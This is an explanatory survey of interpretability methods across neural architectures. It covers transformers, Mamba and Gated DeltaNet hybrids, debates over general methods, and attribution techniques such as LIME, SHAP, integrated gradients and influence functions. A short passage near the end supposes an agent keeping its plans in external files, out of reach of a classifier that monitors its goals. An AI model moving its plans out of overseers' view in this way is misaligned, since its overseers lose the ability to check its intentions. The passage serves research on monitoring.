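# Interpretability methods that work across neural network architectures

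## Neural network architectures and what a method can depend on

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally and why they produce the outputs they do. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and its architecture specifies which operations the function applies, in what order, and how information passes between them. Researchers developed most of today's interpretability tools on one architecture, the transformer, which underlies chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Other architectures are also widely used, and a tool made for transformers may need changes to work on them, or may not work at all. An architecture-general method is one that researchers can apply to many architectures without reinventing it for each.

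### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)
- y = 0.5h₁ + h₂

The six multipliers (1, 1, 1, −2, 0.5 and 1) are the parameters, also called weights. The forward pass computes the output from the input. For the input (3, 1), it gives h₁ = 4, h₂ = 1 and y = 3. The values 4 and 1 are activations, which change with the input while the parameters stay fixed. Without the max operation, the two steps would reduce to a single weighted sum.

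Suppose the correct output for (3, 1) is 5. The squared error, or loss, is (3 − 5)² = 4. The gradient of the loss with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. For the weight 0.5, the gradient is 2 × (3 − 5) × 4 = −16, so raising that weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves every parameter a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the weight 0.5 becomes 0.66, and after all six parameters have moved, the output for (3, 1) is about 4.23. Training repeats this over many examples. Developers choose the training procedure but don't choose the resulting parameter values, so understanding the trained network requires studying it.

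Gradients are useful for interpretation as well as training. At the input (3, 1), before the training step, the output rises by 1.5 per unit of x₁ and falls by 1.5 per unit of x₂, which is a crude explanation of that output.

### The main designs

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small grid of weights (a filter) at every location, so a filter for vertical edges finds them anywhere in the picture. Pooling layers then summarise neighbouring locations.

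A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, and each layer adds two more vectors to it, one from an attention module and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a much larger version of the network above. The running total is called the residual stream. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the contributions of all the modules, so a researcher can examine each contribution separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives this additive structure as one reason why transformers suit internal analysis.

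The MLP treats each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Attention computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. The network has to keep the keys and values of the whole text, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Total computation grows with the square of the length.

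Recurrent networks avoid that growth. They read tokens in order and fold each one into a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size. The older kind includes the LSTM, common in language processing before transformers. Newer kinds include RWKV and state-space models such as Mamba, in which the input itself controls how much of the state survives each step. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, write several of these designs in a common notation. The state is a matrix S that stores values v under keys k, and multiplying S by a query q reads it. The designs differ in how they write. Suppose that S holds the value 5 under a key of length one, and the next token brings the value 7 under the same key:

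| Layer | Update rule | Value then read under that key | What remains under unrelated keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S ← S + vkᵀ | 12 | everything |
| Mamba-2, α = 0.9 | S ← αS + vkᵀ | 11.5 | 90% |
| DeltaNet, β = 1 | S ← S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | 7 | everything |
| Gated DeltaNet, α = 0.9, β = 1 | S ← αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | 7 | 90% |

Linear attention adds the new value to the old one. The delta rule in the last two rows erases the old value before writing the new one. The factor α lets a network clear its whole memory when the subject changes. The network computes α and β separately for each token.

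A fixed-size memory matrix can keep only as many fully separate keys as the key vectors have dimensions, and beyond that the entries interfere. Yang and colleagues tested models of 1.3 billion parameters on finding a passkey in a long text. Between about 1,000 and about 8,000 tokens, Mamba-2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 30.4%, while Gated DeltaNet's fell only from 98.4% to 91.8%. On a second retrieval test, where the target was a number, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy fell from 100% to 29.6%. Someone who searches a recurrent state for an early detail may therefore be looking for something the network has already lost. A transformer doesn't have this problem when it stores all its keys and values.

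Many recent models are hybrids, so interpreting a network that is only partly a transformer is now an ordinary task. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) describes a model that combines layers of a refined Gated DeltaNet with layers of full attention, which cuts the store of keys and values by up to 75%. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls essentially a scaled-up production version of that model. Small research models have also become hybrids. Pythia, a family of transformers from 2023, became a standard object of study because its makers published intermediate stages of training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, describes a successor with 80% Gated DeltaNet layers and 20% full-attention layers.

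Two further changes can combine with any of these. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 routed experts, 16 of which act on a given token. Diffusion language models change the order of generation. They start from a noisy or blank sequence and fill in many positions over repeated passes, often using a transformer. Many interpretability studies measure what a model does by its predicted next token, and Barez and colleagues point out that a diffusion model has no direct equivalent.

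### Interpretability and its mechanistic branch

The term "mechanistic interpretability" usually refers to work on a network's internals, but researchers define it so differently that it is a poor guide to what a method needs from a network. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses. The narrowest covers only research that establishes causal mechanisms inside the network, and a broader technical one covers any study of activations or weights. The other two are cultural and refer either to work from one particular community or to all AI interpretability. Barez and colleagues stay close to the narrowest use and require both engagement with internals and an intervention that supports a causal claim. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead define mechanistic work by its aim of explaining how a model solves a whole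 class of problems, whereas earlier methods were used to explain why a model made one particular decision.

Research on network internals is older than the transformer. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read sentences word by word. Others in the early 1990s extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks. Convolutional networks became the main subject once deep learning began to work on images. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus showed that early layers of one such network, AlexNet, responded to edges and later layers to more complex patterns. Meanwhile, language researchers found single units in LSTMs that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

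Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles on circuits in convolutional networks for images. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with their connections, that is supposed to carry out a particular behaviour. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output and were then under heavy criticism. The series turned to language models in 2021, and transformers have dominated the field since. The idea of a circuit has therefore already moved between architectures once, but researchers had to replace image filters with attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) and work out what those do.

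### Two meanings of "general"

A black-box method uses only a network's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method uses its activations, gradients or parameters. Some researchers reserve the word "model-agnostic" for black-box methods. Because these methods don't depend on a model's internal structure, they would run equally well on a decision tree.

Others object that a white-box method, which uses a network's internals, can still work on new architectures if the internals it relies on are common to many networks. For example, the gradient of an output with respect to an input exists for any network that gradient descent can train, with or without attention. Some white-box methods are more general than others, and a claim that one is general needs testing on each new family of architectures. There is a separate dispute over whether this generality is worth pursuing.

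Even a black-box method, which assumes nothing about the inside of a network, can make quite a few assumptions about its inputs and outputs. A procedure that deletes one word at a time assumes an input made of words, and one that scores the probability of the next token assumes a model that produces tokens in sequence.

### Four kinds of dependence

The access that a method needs is the easiest to check. In the small network above, someone with black-box access could vary x₁ and x₂ and record y. Someone who can also access the activations could set h₂ to zero and measure that unit's contribution by seeing y drop from 3 to 2. If a company offers a model only through a website, its users can't run the second experiment, whatever the architecture.

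A method also depends on where it reads or writes. An attention map, for example, requires attention weights, which a Mamba network does not compute. Sometimes equivalent quantities can be derived algebraically. Expanding the Mamba-2 rule over all earlier tokens turns the output at token t into a weighted sum of past values, where the weight on token i is the match between its key and the current query, shrunk by every α since. These weights can serve as attention weights, though they can be negative and need not sum to one. Tying a method to a specific component is risky even within transformers. Sharkey and colleagues collect evidence that single neurons and single attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may extend over several layers. A method that can read any vector of activations is more likely to work across architectures than one that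 needs a particular component.

A method may also assume that a network represents information in a particular form. The most common assumption is that each feature, a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The activation vector is then roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Sparse autoencoders rely on this assumption when they split activations into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Barez and colleagues regard the assumption as a useful approximation with known exceptions, and the methods they survey were tried mostly on transformers. A recurrent state adds a difficulty because it is a matrix that associates keys with values. Someone who knows a key can easily read its value, but the value can look like noise to someone who treats the matrix as one long list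 of numbers.

Some methods depend on the network's training. Tracing an output to the training examples behind it requires those examples, and finding out when an ability appeared requires checkpoints saved during training. Ai2 published 1,707 such checkpoints for Olmicro, but neither analysis is possible with only the finished network. Other methods require a special training regime, such as one that forces most weights to zero so that the remaining connections are few enough to follow. Even if such a method works across architectures, it can't be applied to a network already trained in the ordinary way.

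### Method transfer and finding transfer

"Generality" often refers to either of two claims. One is that a technique works on a new architecture (method transfer), and the other is that what the technique revealed in the old architecture is also true of the new one (finding transfer). Barez and colleagues list cases of method transfer in which researchers have adapted techniques such as steering vectors (directions added to activations to change behaviour) and knowledge editing (changes to weights that alter a stored fact) to state-space or vision-language models, with varying success. These cases don't establish whether a Mamba network stores facts the way a transformer does.

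*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid networks, the linear-attention layers construct the query and the softmax-attention layers perform the lookup. This finding transferred between hybrids using Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, but those two layers are similar, differing only in the delta rule (see the table of update rules). The lookup half of the arrangement could not exist in a network without softmax attention. The arrangement also varied with model size, as larger models spread part of the computation over several blocks.

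Whether a finding can apply to other architectures depends partly on how researchers word it. Transformers often continue "ABABA" with "B" using induction heads, pairs of attention heads that locate the earlier "A" and copy what came after it. This description cannot hold for a network without attention heads. A more general description, that the network continues patterns by looking up what followed the last occurrence of the current token, could hold for any architecture, and researchers can test it on any of them.

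A negative result is harder to interpret. Suppose a simple classifier detects a concept in a transformer's residual stream but not in the state of a recurrent network. The recurrent network may lack the concept, represent it somewhere else, or represent it in a form the classifier cannot detect. If the network's behaviour shows that it uses the concept, we can rule out the first explanation and attribute the failure to the method.

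## Whether interpretability methods need to be general

Researchers can tailor an interpretability tool to the transformer and adapt it later if another architecture takes over, or they can spend more effort now on a tool that works across many architectures. They disagree about whether the extra effort is worthwhile, mainly because they disagree about how much architectures will change and how much work each change will require.

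### The case for general methods

The simplest argument for general methods has two premises: adapting an existing method to a new architecture takes substantial work, and a change of architecture large enough to break existing methods is at least somewhat likely. If both are true, some researchers should be working on methods that would still work after such a change.

Suppose a general version of a tool takes two months longer to build than a transformer version, and adapting the transformer version later would take five months. The general version saves time on average if the chance of needing to adapt the tool is above 40%. A lower chance is enough to justify building it if several architecture changes are likely, or if a dangerous system might be running while researchers are still adapting their tools.

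Some critics of current safety research think it takes for granted that the internals of AI systems will stay similar enough for today's tools to keep working. This worry has some historical support. Researchers studied recurrent networks by following a hidden state from one step to the next. Transformers use attention, which lets information move directly between distant tokens, so researchers needed new tools for them, and some of the older work lost its value.

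Even if two networks carry out the same algorithm, the tools for interpreting one may not help with the other. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can run any program that an ordinary computer can. But someone who learned to debug a program inside the Game of Life would have little idea how to debug the same program on a laptop.

General methods might also be better methods, even for someone who only studies transformers. If networks with different architectures learn similar algorithms from the same data, then a method that doesn't depend on attention heads is more likely to track the algorithm than the details of one implementation. But generality is only weak evidence of quality. Saliency maps can be applied to almost any network trained by gradient descent, and researchers have still heavily criticized them as unreliable.

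### The case against

Stefan Heimersheim, a mechanistic interpretability researcher previously at Apollo Research and FAR.AI, considers architecture independence nice to have but unimportant in itself. In a note in *StefanHex's Shortform*, Heimersheim argues that the biggest hurdle is understanding any one AI that produces language at least as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Nobody can write an ordinary program that speaks English, and nobody knows how GPT-2 does it. Heimersheim expects the first success to be much harder than the second, just as understanding one alien mind would make the next easier to understand. Success with an image network would matter less, because image networks seem much less capable.

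If this is right, researchers should choose whichever language model is easiest to study and use every convenient feature of its architecture. The argument is hard to test because nobody has fully understood even one model yet. It also depends on the second model being similar to the first. People often want general methods because they doubt that current kinds of language models will lead to the most capable AI. If they are right, understanding the first model may help less with understanding the second.

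Heimersheim later made a related argument about larger models. Some methods don't start from human concepts and rely only on mathematical structure, such as the assumption that activations are sparse combinations of features. If that structure holds in four successive generations of a model, it will probably hold in the fifth, even if the fifth has concepts that no human has, because there is no obvious reason for stranger concepts to have a different mathematical structure. Methods that start from human concepts are more likely to fail, and full circuit analysis should get gradually harder as models grow. This argument is a good reason to expect some tools to keep working as models get larger, but a weaker reason to expect them to work on a new architecture, which can change the mathematical structure directly.

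Another reply is that the principle behind a tool is often more general than the tool. ROME, a method for editing facts in transformers, is an example. It first locates a fact by causal tracing: the researcher corrupts the input, restores the original activations one at a time, and sees which of them brings the right answer back. This works wherever someone can overwrite activations. ROME then changes one weight matrix W so that a chosen key k produces a new value v. In its simplest form, for a key of length one, the edit is

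W ← W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

After the edit, W returns v for the key k and gives the same output as before for any vector at right angles to k. The formula contains nothing specific to transformers, and DeltaNet makes the same update to its own memory when β = 1. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau applied both steps to Mamba in April 2024, so at least in this case a close analogue existed and researchers found it quickly.

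The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper regards mechanistic interpretability as a form of program synthesis, and thinks the safety community's failure to see this has led to a lot of unproductive work on toy problems. On this view, the hard part is working out which program a network has learned. That would be hard on any architecture, and rewriting a tool to read different activations would be a small part of the work.

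A method can also be so general that it reveals very little about a network. Any neural network run on a computer is a special case of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, so a theorem about all Turing machines would cover every future architecture. But few useful theorems of that kind exist, and no general procedure can even determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Black-box methods have a similar problem. Suppose a classifier recognises dolphins by the blue background when they are in water and by their shape when they aren't. Someone who changes parts of a few ocean photographs and watches the output might conclude that the classifier uses only the background. With access to the internals, they could look for the mechanism that recognises shape and work out when the network uses it.

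Finally, safety may not require tools for every architecture. If people can interpret one model at each level of capability, they can use only that model. This works only if developers are willing to forgo the others, and they have incentives not to. Hybrids save memory, and a company that stayed with a better-understood architecture would give up that advantage. This approach also doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a model that somebody else has already deployed.

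### Architectures in use in 2026

Several of the best-known open-weight model families have already moved away from the pure transformer. Kimi K3 is both a hybrid and a mixture of experts. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet layers, even in its smallest, 0.8-billion-parameter version. *Who Asks, Who Answers* also cites other hybrids, including IBM's Granite 4.0, Nvidia's Nemotron-H and AI21's Jamba, which all combine attention with Mamba layers. Some diffusion language models have open weights too. LLaDA, an early large one from 2025, fills in masked tokens using a transformer in which every position can attend to every other.

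Companies that keep their weights closed disclose much less. OpenAI declined to reveal the architecture or size of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Google has described Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 as mixture-of-experts transformers without giving their sizes, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers have described Claude 3.5 Haiku as a transformer. These are all older models, so an outsider can't infer from them what these companies use now, or tell whether a tool developed on open models would need changes.

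The architectures we can see mostly recombine familiar parts. The open models named above are all still layered networks trained by gradient descent, and most still have a residual stream, so a tool that reads the residual stream can be applied to nearly all of them. But a tool that reads attention weights would miss most of the layers in a hybrid such as Ai2's Olmicro.

Architectures have already changed enough to break some transformer tools, but not all of them. The two-question argument is much stronger for tools that depend on attention heads than for tools that need only a vector of activations.

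### How long new architectures have waited for tools

The time between a new architecture's release and the first interpretability tools for it roughly indicates how hard it is to adapt existing methods. Mamba appeared in December 2023. By March 2024, Ali and colleagues had shown that its computation is equivalent to a hidden form of attention, and had used this to build what they called the first tools for interpreting Mamba models. They still had to modify the transformer tools to use the equivalence.

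Interpretability work took longer to appear for Gated DeltaNet, which Yang and colleagues published in December 2024. *WriteSAE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder redesigned for its matrix memory, and *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes a way to trace an output back to input tokens through the layer's successive memory updates. The delay was longer still for multi-head latent attention, a variant of attention that compresses the keys and values into a small shared vector to save memory. DeepSeek-V2 introduced it in May 2024, and *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a study of what that vector contains.

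| Design | Published | Interpretability work | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | December 2023 | Attention-like maps (Ali and colleagues) | March 2024 | 3 months |
| Mamba | December 2023 | Locating and editing facts (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau) | April 2024 | 4 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | *WriteSAE* | May 2026 | 17 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | *DeltaTrace* | October 2026 | 22 months |
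| Gated DeltaNet, in hybrids | December 2024 | *Who Asks, Who Answers* | November 2026 | 23 months |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | *Through the Bottleneck* | July 2026 | 26 months |

Apart from the work of Ali and colleagues, these studies may not be the first of their kind. The delays for Gated DeltaNet and latent attention are therefore upper limits on the time to a first tool.

The delays reflect interest as well as difficulty. Mamba attracted interest immediately, and its developers released trained models of several sizes that anyone could study. Gated DeltaNet was at first one of many proposals for cheaper attention. It became much more important to interpret in September 2025, when Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, a large open model built on it. *WriteSAE* appeared eight months later. Multi-head latent attention has the longest delay in the table even though it is closer to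 ordinary attention than Mamba is, which is the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty were the main cause.

Some of the work in the table also needed few new methods. *Through the Bottleneck* uses ordinary linear classifiers on the compressed vector and the standard analysis of induction heads. It replaces activation patching with a measure that takes less compute, which records how much a corrupted input changes the compressed vector at each layer and position and weights this by the drop in the probability of the right output. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is only correlational, because they never restore the original vector. They chose it to save compute, not because latent attention ruled out full activation patching.

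This record mostly supports the people who aren't worried, because researchers adapted tools to each of these designs within months of paying serious attention to it. But eight months is a long delay if a company is deploying the model in the meantime, and a first tool is far from a full set.

### Small changes to an existing design

New variants are arriving faster than interpretability tools. *FG²-GDN* (2026), which gives Gated DeltaNet finer control over its memory, appeared in April. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), a possible successor to Gated DeltaNet, followed in May, the same month as *WriteSAE*, a tool for studying the original layer's state. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) came in November.

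Each variant brings modest gains. With a memory of the same size, Gated DeltaNet-2 raised a purely recurrent model's average score on nine language benchmarks from 52.07 to 53.11. The mathematical changes are also modest. For example, Gated DeltaNet has one gate, α, for the whole memory, while Kimi Delta Attention (the layer used in Kimi Linear) and Gated DeltaNet-2 have a separate gate for each coordinate of the key vector. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes many of these layers in a single notation.

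The attention-like weights derived earlier for Mamba-2 show how this affects a tool. Each weight is the match between key and query, shrunk by every gate since. In this example, the key and query are both (1, 1) and ten steps have passed.

- With a single gate of 0.9, the weight is 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70.
- With separate gates of 0.9 and 0.5 for the two channels, it is 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.35.

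The tool needs a one-line change and still returns one weight for each earlier token. If the designer had made the gates vary along the values instead of the keys, each coordinate of the output would have its own weight on an earlier token, and no single number would describe how much the network attends to that token. That change would be just as small for the designer, but the interpretability researcher would have to rethink what the tool reports.

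Someone who expects more variants of this sort can get most of the useful generality by writing a tool for the shared notation instead of for one layer. This takes far less work than developing a method that works on any network, and it covers the changes that are happening now. It would not help with a design that had no keys, values or memory of this kind.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research could speed up both inventing new architectures and adapting interpretability tools to them. If both became ten times faster, a delay of 17 months would shrink to less than two months, but new architectures would also arrive ten times as often, so tools would be missing for the same share of the time.

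AI agents may not speed up architecture design and interpretability equally. Someone who invents a new layer can train a small model and check its score. To choose the gates for Integral DeltaNet, for example, its designers trained four versions with 340 million parameters each on 15 billion tokens and compared the results. Agents are well suited to this kind of repeated testing. Interpretability has no equally simple score for whether an explanation is correct, so an agent could produce many plausible explanations of a new network without anyone knowing which to trust. But porting a tool that already works is mostly programming, and there is a known result on the old architecture to compare against. I expect automation to make tools easier to adapt well before we can use it to determine whether their output is right.

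Heimersheim argues that automating AI research could give slow, fundamental interpretability work enough time to succeed, because it would fit decades of research time into months or years. This is a reply to people who think such work should have a low priority if automation is coming soon, because there won't be time for it to pay off. The extra research time would also make it easier to adapt specialised tools, weakening the case for building general ones in advance. That depends on somebody giving a large share of the automated labour to interpretability.

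More worryingly, automated research may produce designs unlike anything a human would choose. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate designs, to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the winning circuit had no connection to the path from input to output, but the circuit stopped working properly without them. It used electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts of the chip. A method that traced only the wiring would have missed these effects, even if it could handle many different wiring diagrams. If AI systems optimise architectures for performance alone, nothing in the process will favour designs that our interpretability methods can analyse.

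Some changes to AI systems can make an interpretability method less effective without changing the architecture. Suppose a simple classifier detects a model's goals in its activations, and a developer then builds the model into an agent that keeps its plans in external files. The classifier might detect much less, because part of what it was meant to detect would now be in the files. An interpretability method that worked on every neural network would have the same problem.

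## Attributing an output to inputs and training examples

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among parts of the input or examples in the training data. Several require only running the network, and most others need its gradients, so they are natural to try first on an unfamiliar architecture. But their results are easy to misread, and researchers have proved that some popular methods are unreliable for the questions people most often use them to answer.

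### Occlusion

The simplest attribution method is to hide part of the input and see how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), to find out whether an image classifier was recognising an object or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the change in the output at each position. The results form a heat map of how much covering each region changed the output.

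Occlusion works on any network whose input has removable parts, such as words, pixels or the columns of a table. The researcher must choose a single number to explain, such as the score of one class or the probability of a particular next token. For a diffusion language model, the researcher must also choose which positions to score and at which denoising pass.

The grey square can mislead, since the score may fall only because the network was never trained on photographs with grey squares in them. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses a patch of random pixels, but such a patch is probably just as unlike the training images.

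Occlusion also handles combinations of inputs badly. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when inputs A and B are both present. Removing either one drops the output to 0, so each gets a credit of 1 and the credits add up to twice the output. If the network instead outputs 1 when at least one of them is present, and both are, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a credit of 0.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many combinations of parts and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave this procedure:

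1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Create thousands of variants, each with a random selection of parts removed, and run the network on all of them.
3. Weight each variant by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Choose a small number of parts and fit a weighted linear model that predicts the network's output from their presence. The coefficients are the explanation.

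For the network that needs both A and B, the four variants give outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the variants are weighted equally, the best linear fit is −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, where a and b are 1 when the input is present and 0 otherwise. A and B get 0.5 each, which seems fair, but the fitted model predicts 0.75 for the full input when the network outputs 1, because no linear model can represent "both". Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this mismatch and showing it to the user along with the explanation.

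LIME can expose a model's mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME attributed the prediction for one post partly to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME needed no changes to work on this classifier, a support vector machine, which has no layers or attention.

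The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no selection of patches will explain the label, since the tone is a property of the whole picture.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of SHAP, now a widely used family of attribution methods. For a set F of n inputs, let v(S) be the network's output when only the inputs in S are present. The Shapley value of input i is

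φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out i. This is easier to understand as an average over orders. If we add the inputs one at a time in a random order, φᵢ is the average change in the output when i arrives. The factorials count how often exactly the inputs in S arrive before it.

For the network that needs both A and B, there are two subsets that leave out A:

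- S is empty. The weight is 0! × 1! / 2! = 0.5, and adding A changes the output by 0.
- S contains B. The weight is 1! × 0! / 2! = 0.5, and adding A changes the output from 0 to 1.

So A gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, B gets the same by symmetry, and the credits now add up to the output.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: the credits add up to the output, an absent input gets no credit, and an input's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. They also showed that LIME returns Shapley values under a particular choice of weights, which forces the linear model to be exact when all the parts are present and when none are. In our example, the fit becomes 0.5a + 0.5b, which correctly gives 1 for the full input.

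An exact calculation needs an output for every subset of the inputs, or about a million outputs for 20 inputs, so practical versions use a sample of the subsets. They also need a way to represent absent inputs, because most networks can't run with an input missing. SHAP substitutes values from other examples and usually treats the inputs as independent. This can produce impossible cases, such as a four-year-old with a driving licence, and the explanation then depends partly on how the network responds to them.

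### Integrated gradients

Computing a gradient takes much less computation than running a network on thousands of variants of an input, but a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z), rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that x doesn't matter, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

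Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The baseline represents the absence of information and is often a black image. The integrated gradient for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the points on the line are 2α. The gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 − 0 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

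The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Computers approximate the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were usually enough to get within 5%. An LSTM translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because its output was so far from linear. Anyone applying the method to a new architecture can check whether the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), and take smaller steps if they don't.

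Smaller steps may not help on a mixture-of-experts network. Completeness requires the output to change continuously along the line, but the output can jump when the router switches from one expert to another. The gradient doesn't capture the jump, so the method doesn't attribute it to any input.

Attribution methods can disagree even on a network where the mathematics works perfectly. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values give 0.5 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Several proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path from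 baseline to input in advance.

### Implementation invariance

If two networks give the same output for every possible input, integrated gradients also gives them the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and argue that every attribution method should have it. Consider these two networks:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

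The two networks compute the same function by different steps. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which use special rules to pass credit backwards through the layers, give different attributions for the two networks.

Methods of this second type are also harder to move between architectures, because someone has to write a rule for each kind of layer. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (*Does Explainability Transfer?*, 2026) tested attribution methods on eight image networks, seven of which used some form of transformer design. They could apply AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, to only one of the seven, because the AttnLRP software had no rules for the kinds of attention in the other six.

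An implementation-invariant method cannot explain how a network computes its function. Suppose one network multiplies small numbers by looking them up in a memorised table and another does long multiplication. If their outputs always agree, the method has to explain both in the same way. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that implementation invariance requires attributions to ignore architecture, and that SHAP also satisfies this axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address "the logic employed by the network".

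Attributions don't show how a model works inside, but some questions don't require that. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model responds to an applicant's race doesn't need to know which layers are responsible. But similar attributions for a transformer and a Mamba model aren't evidence that the two work in similar ways inside. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) makes the same criticism of LIME and SHAP, which measure how sensitive the output is to the input but don't explain the mechanism.

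### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a network's output would change if a particular training example had counted slightly more or less. Retraining the network without the example would directly measure the effect of removing it, but this would take a full training run for every example.

Let θ be the network's parameters, J(θ) its training loss averaged over all examples, and L(z, θ) its loss on one example z. Giving z a little extra weight ε moves the parameters that minimise the loss. The rate at which they move is −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If m is the quantity we want to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer, the influence of z on it is

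I(z) = −∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H⁻¹ is there because the same push moves the parameters further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

In a model with one parameter θ and a loss of ½(θ − z)² on each example z, training on the values 1, 2 and 6 gives their mean, θ = 3. H is 1 and the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence on θ is 3. Deleting the example is the same as setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ falls by 1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 actually gives θ = 1.5. The prediction is off because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in weight, and deleting one of three examples is a large change. With thousands of examples, the error in this model would be negligible.

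Neural networks add another difficulty because training rarely ends at an exact minimum. In 2022, Juhan Bae and colleagues found that influence functions are often a poor match for actual retraining but a much better match for the effect of continuing to train from the final parameters with a penalty for moving far from them.

H is also far too large to compute, since it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Most work on language models uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) explains. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds the layer's part of H from two small matrices, the averages of uuᵀ and δδᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ is the gradient at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with 34 million.

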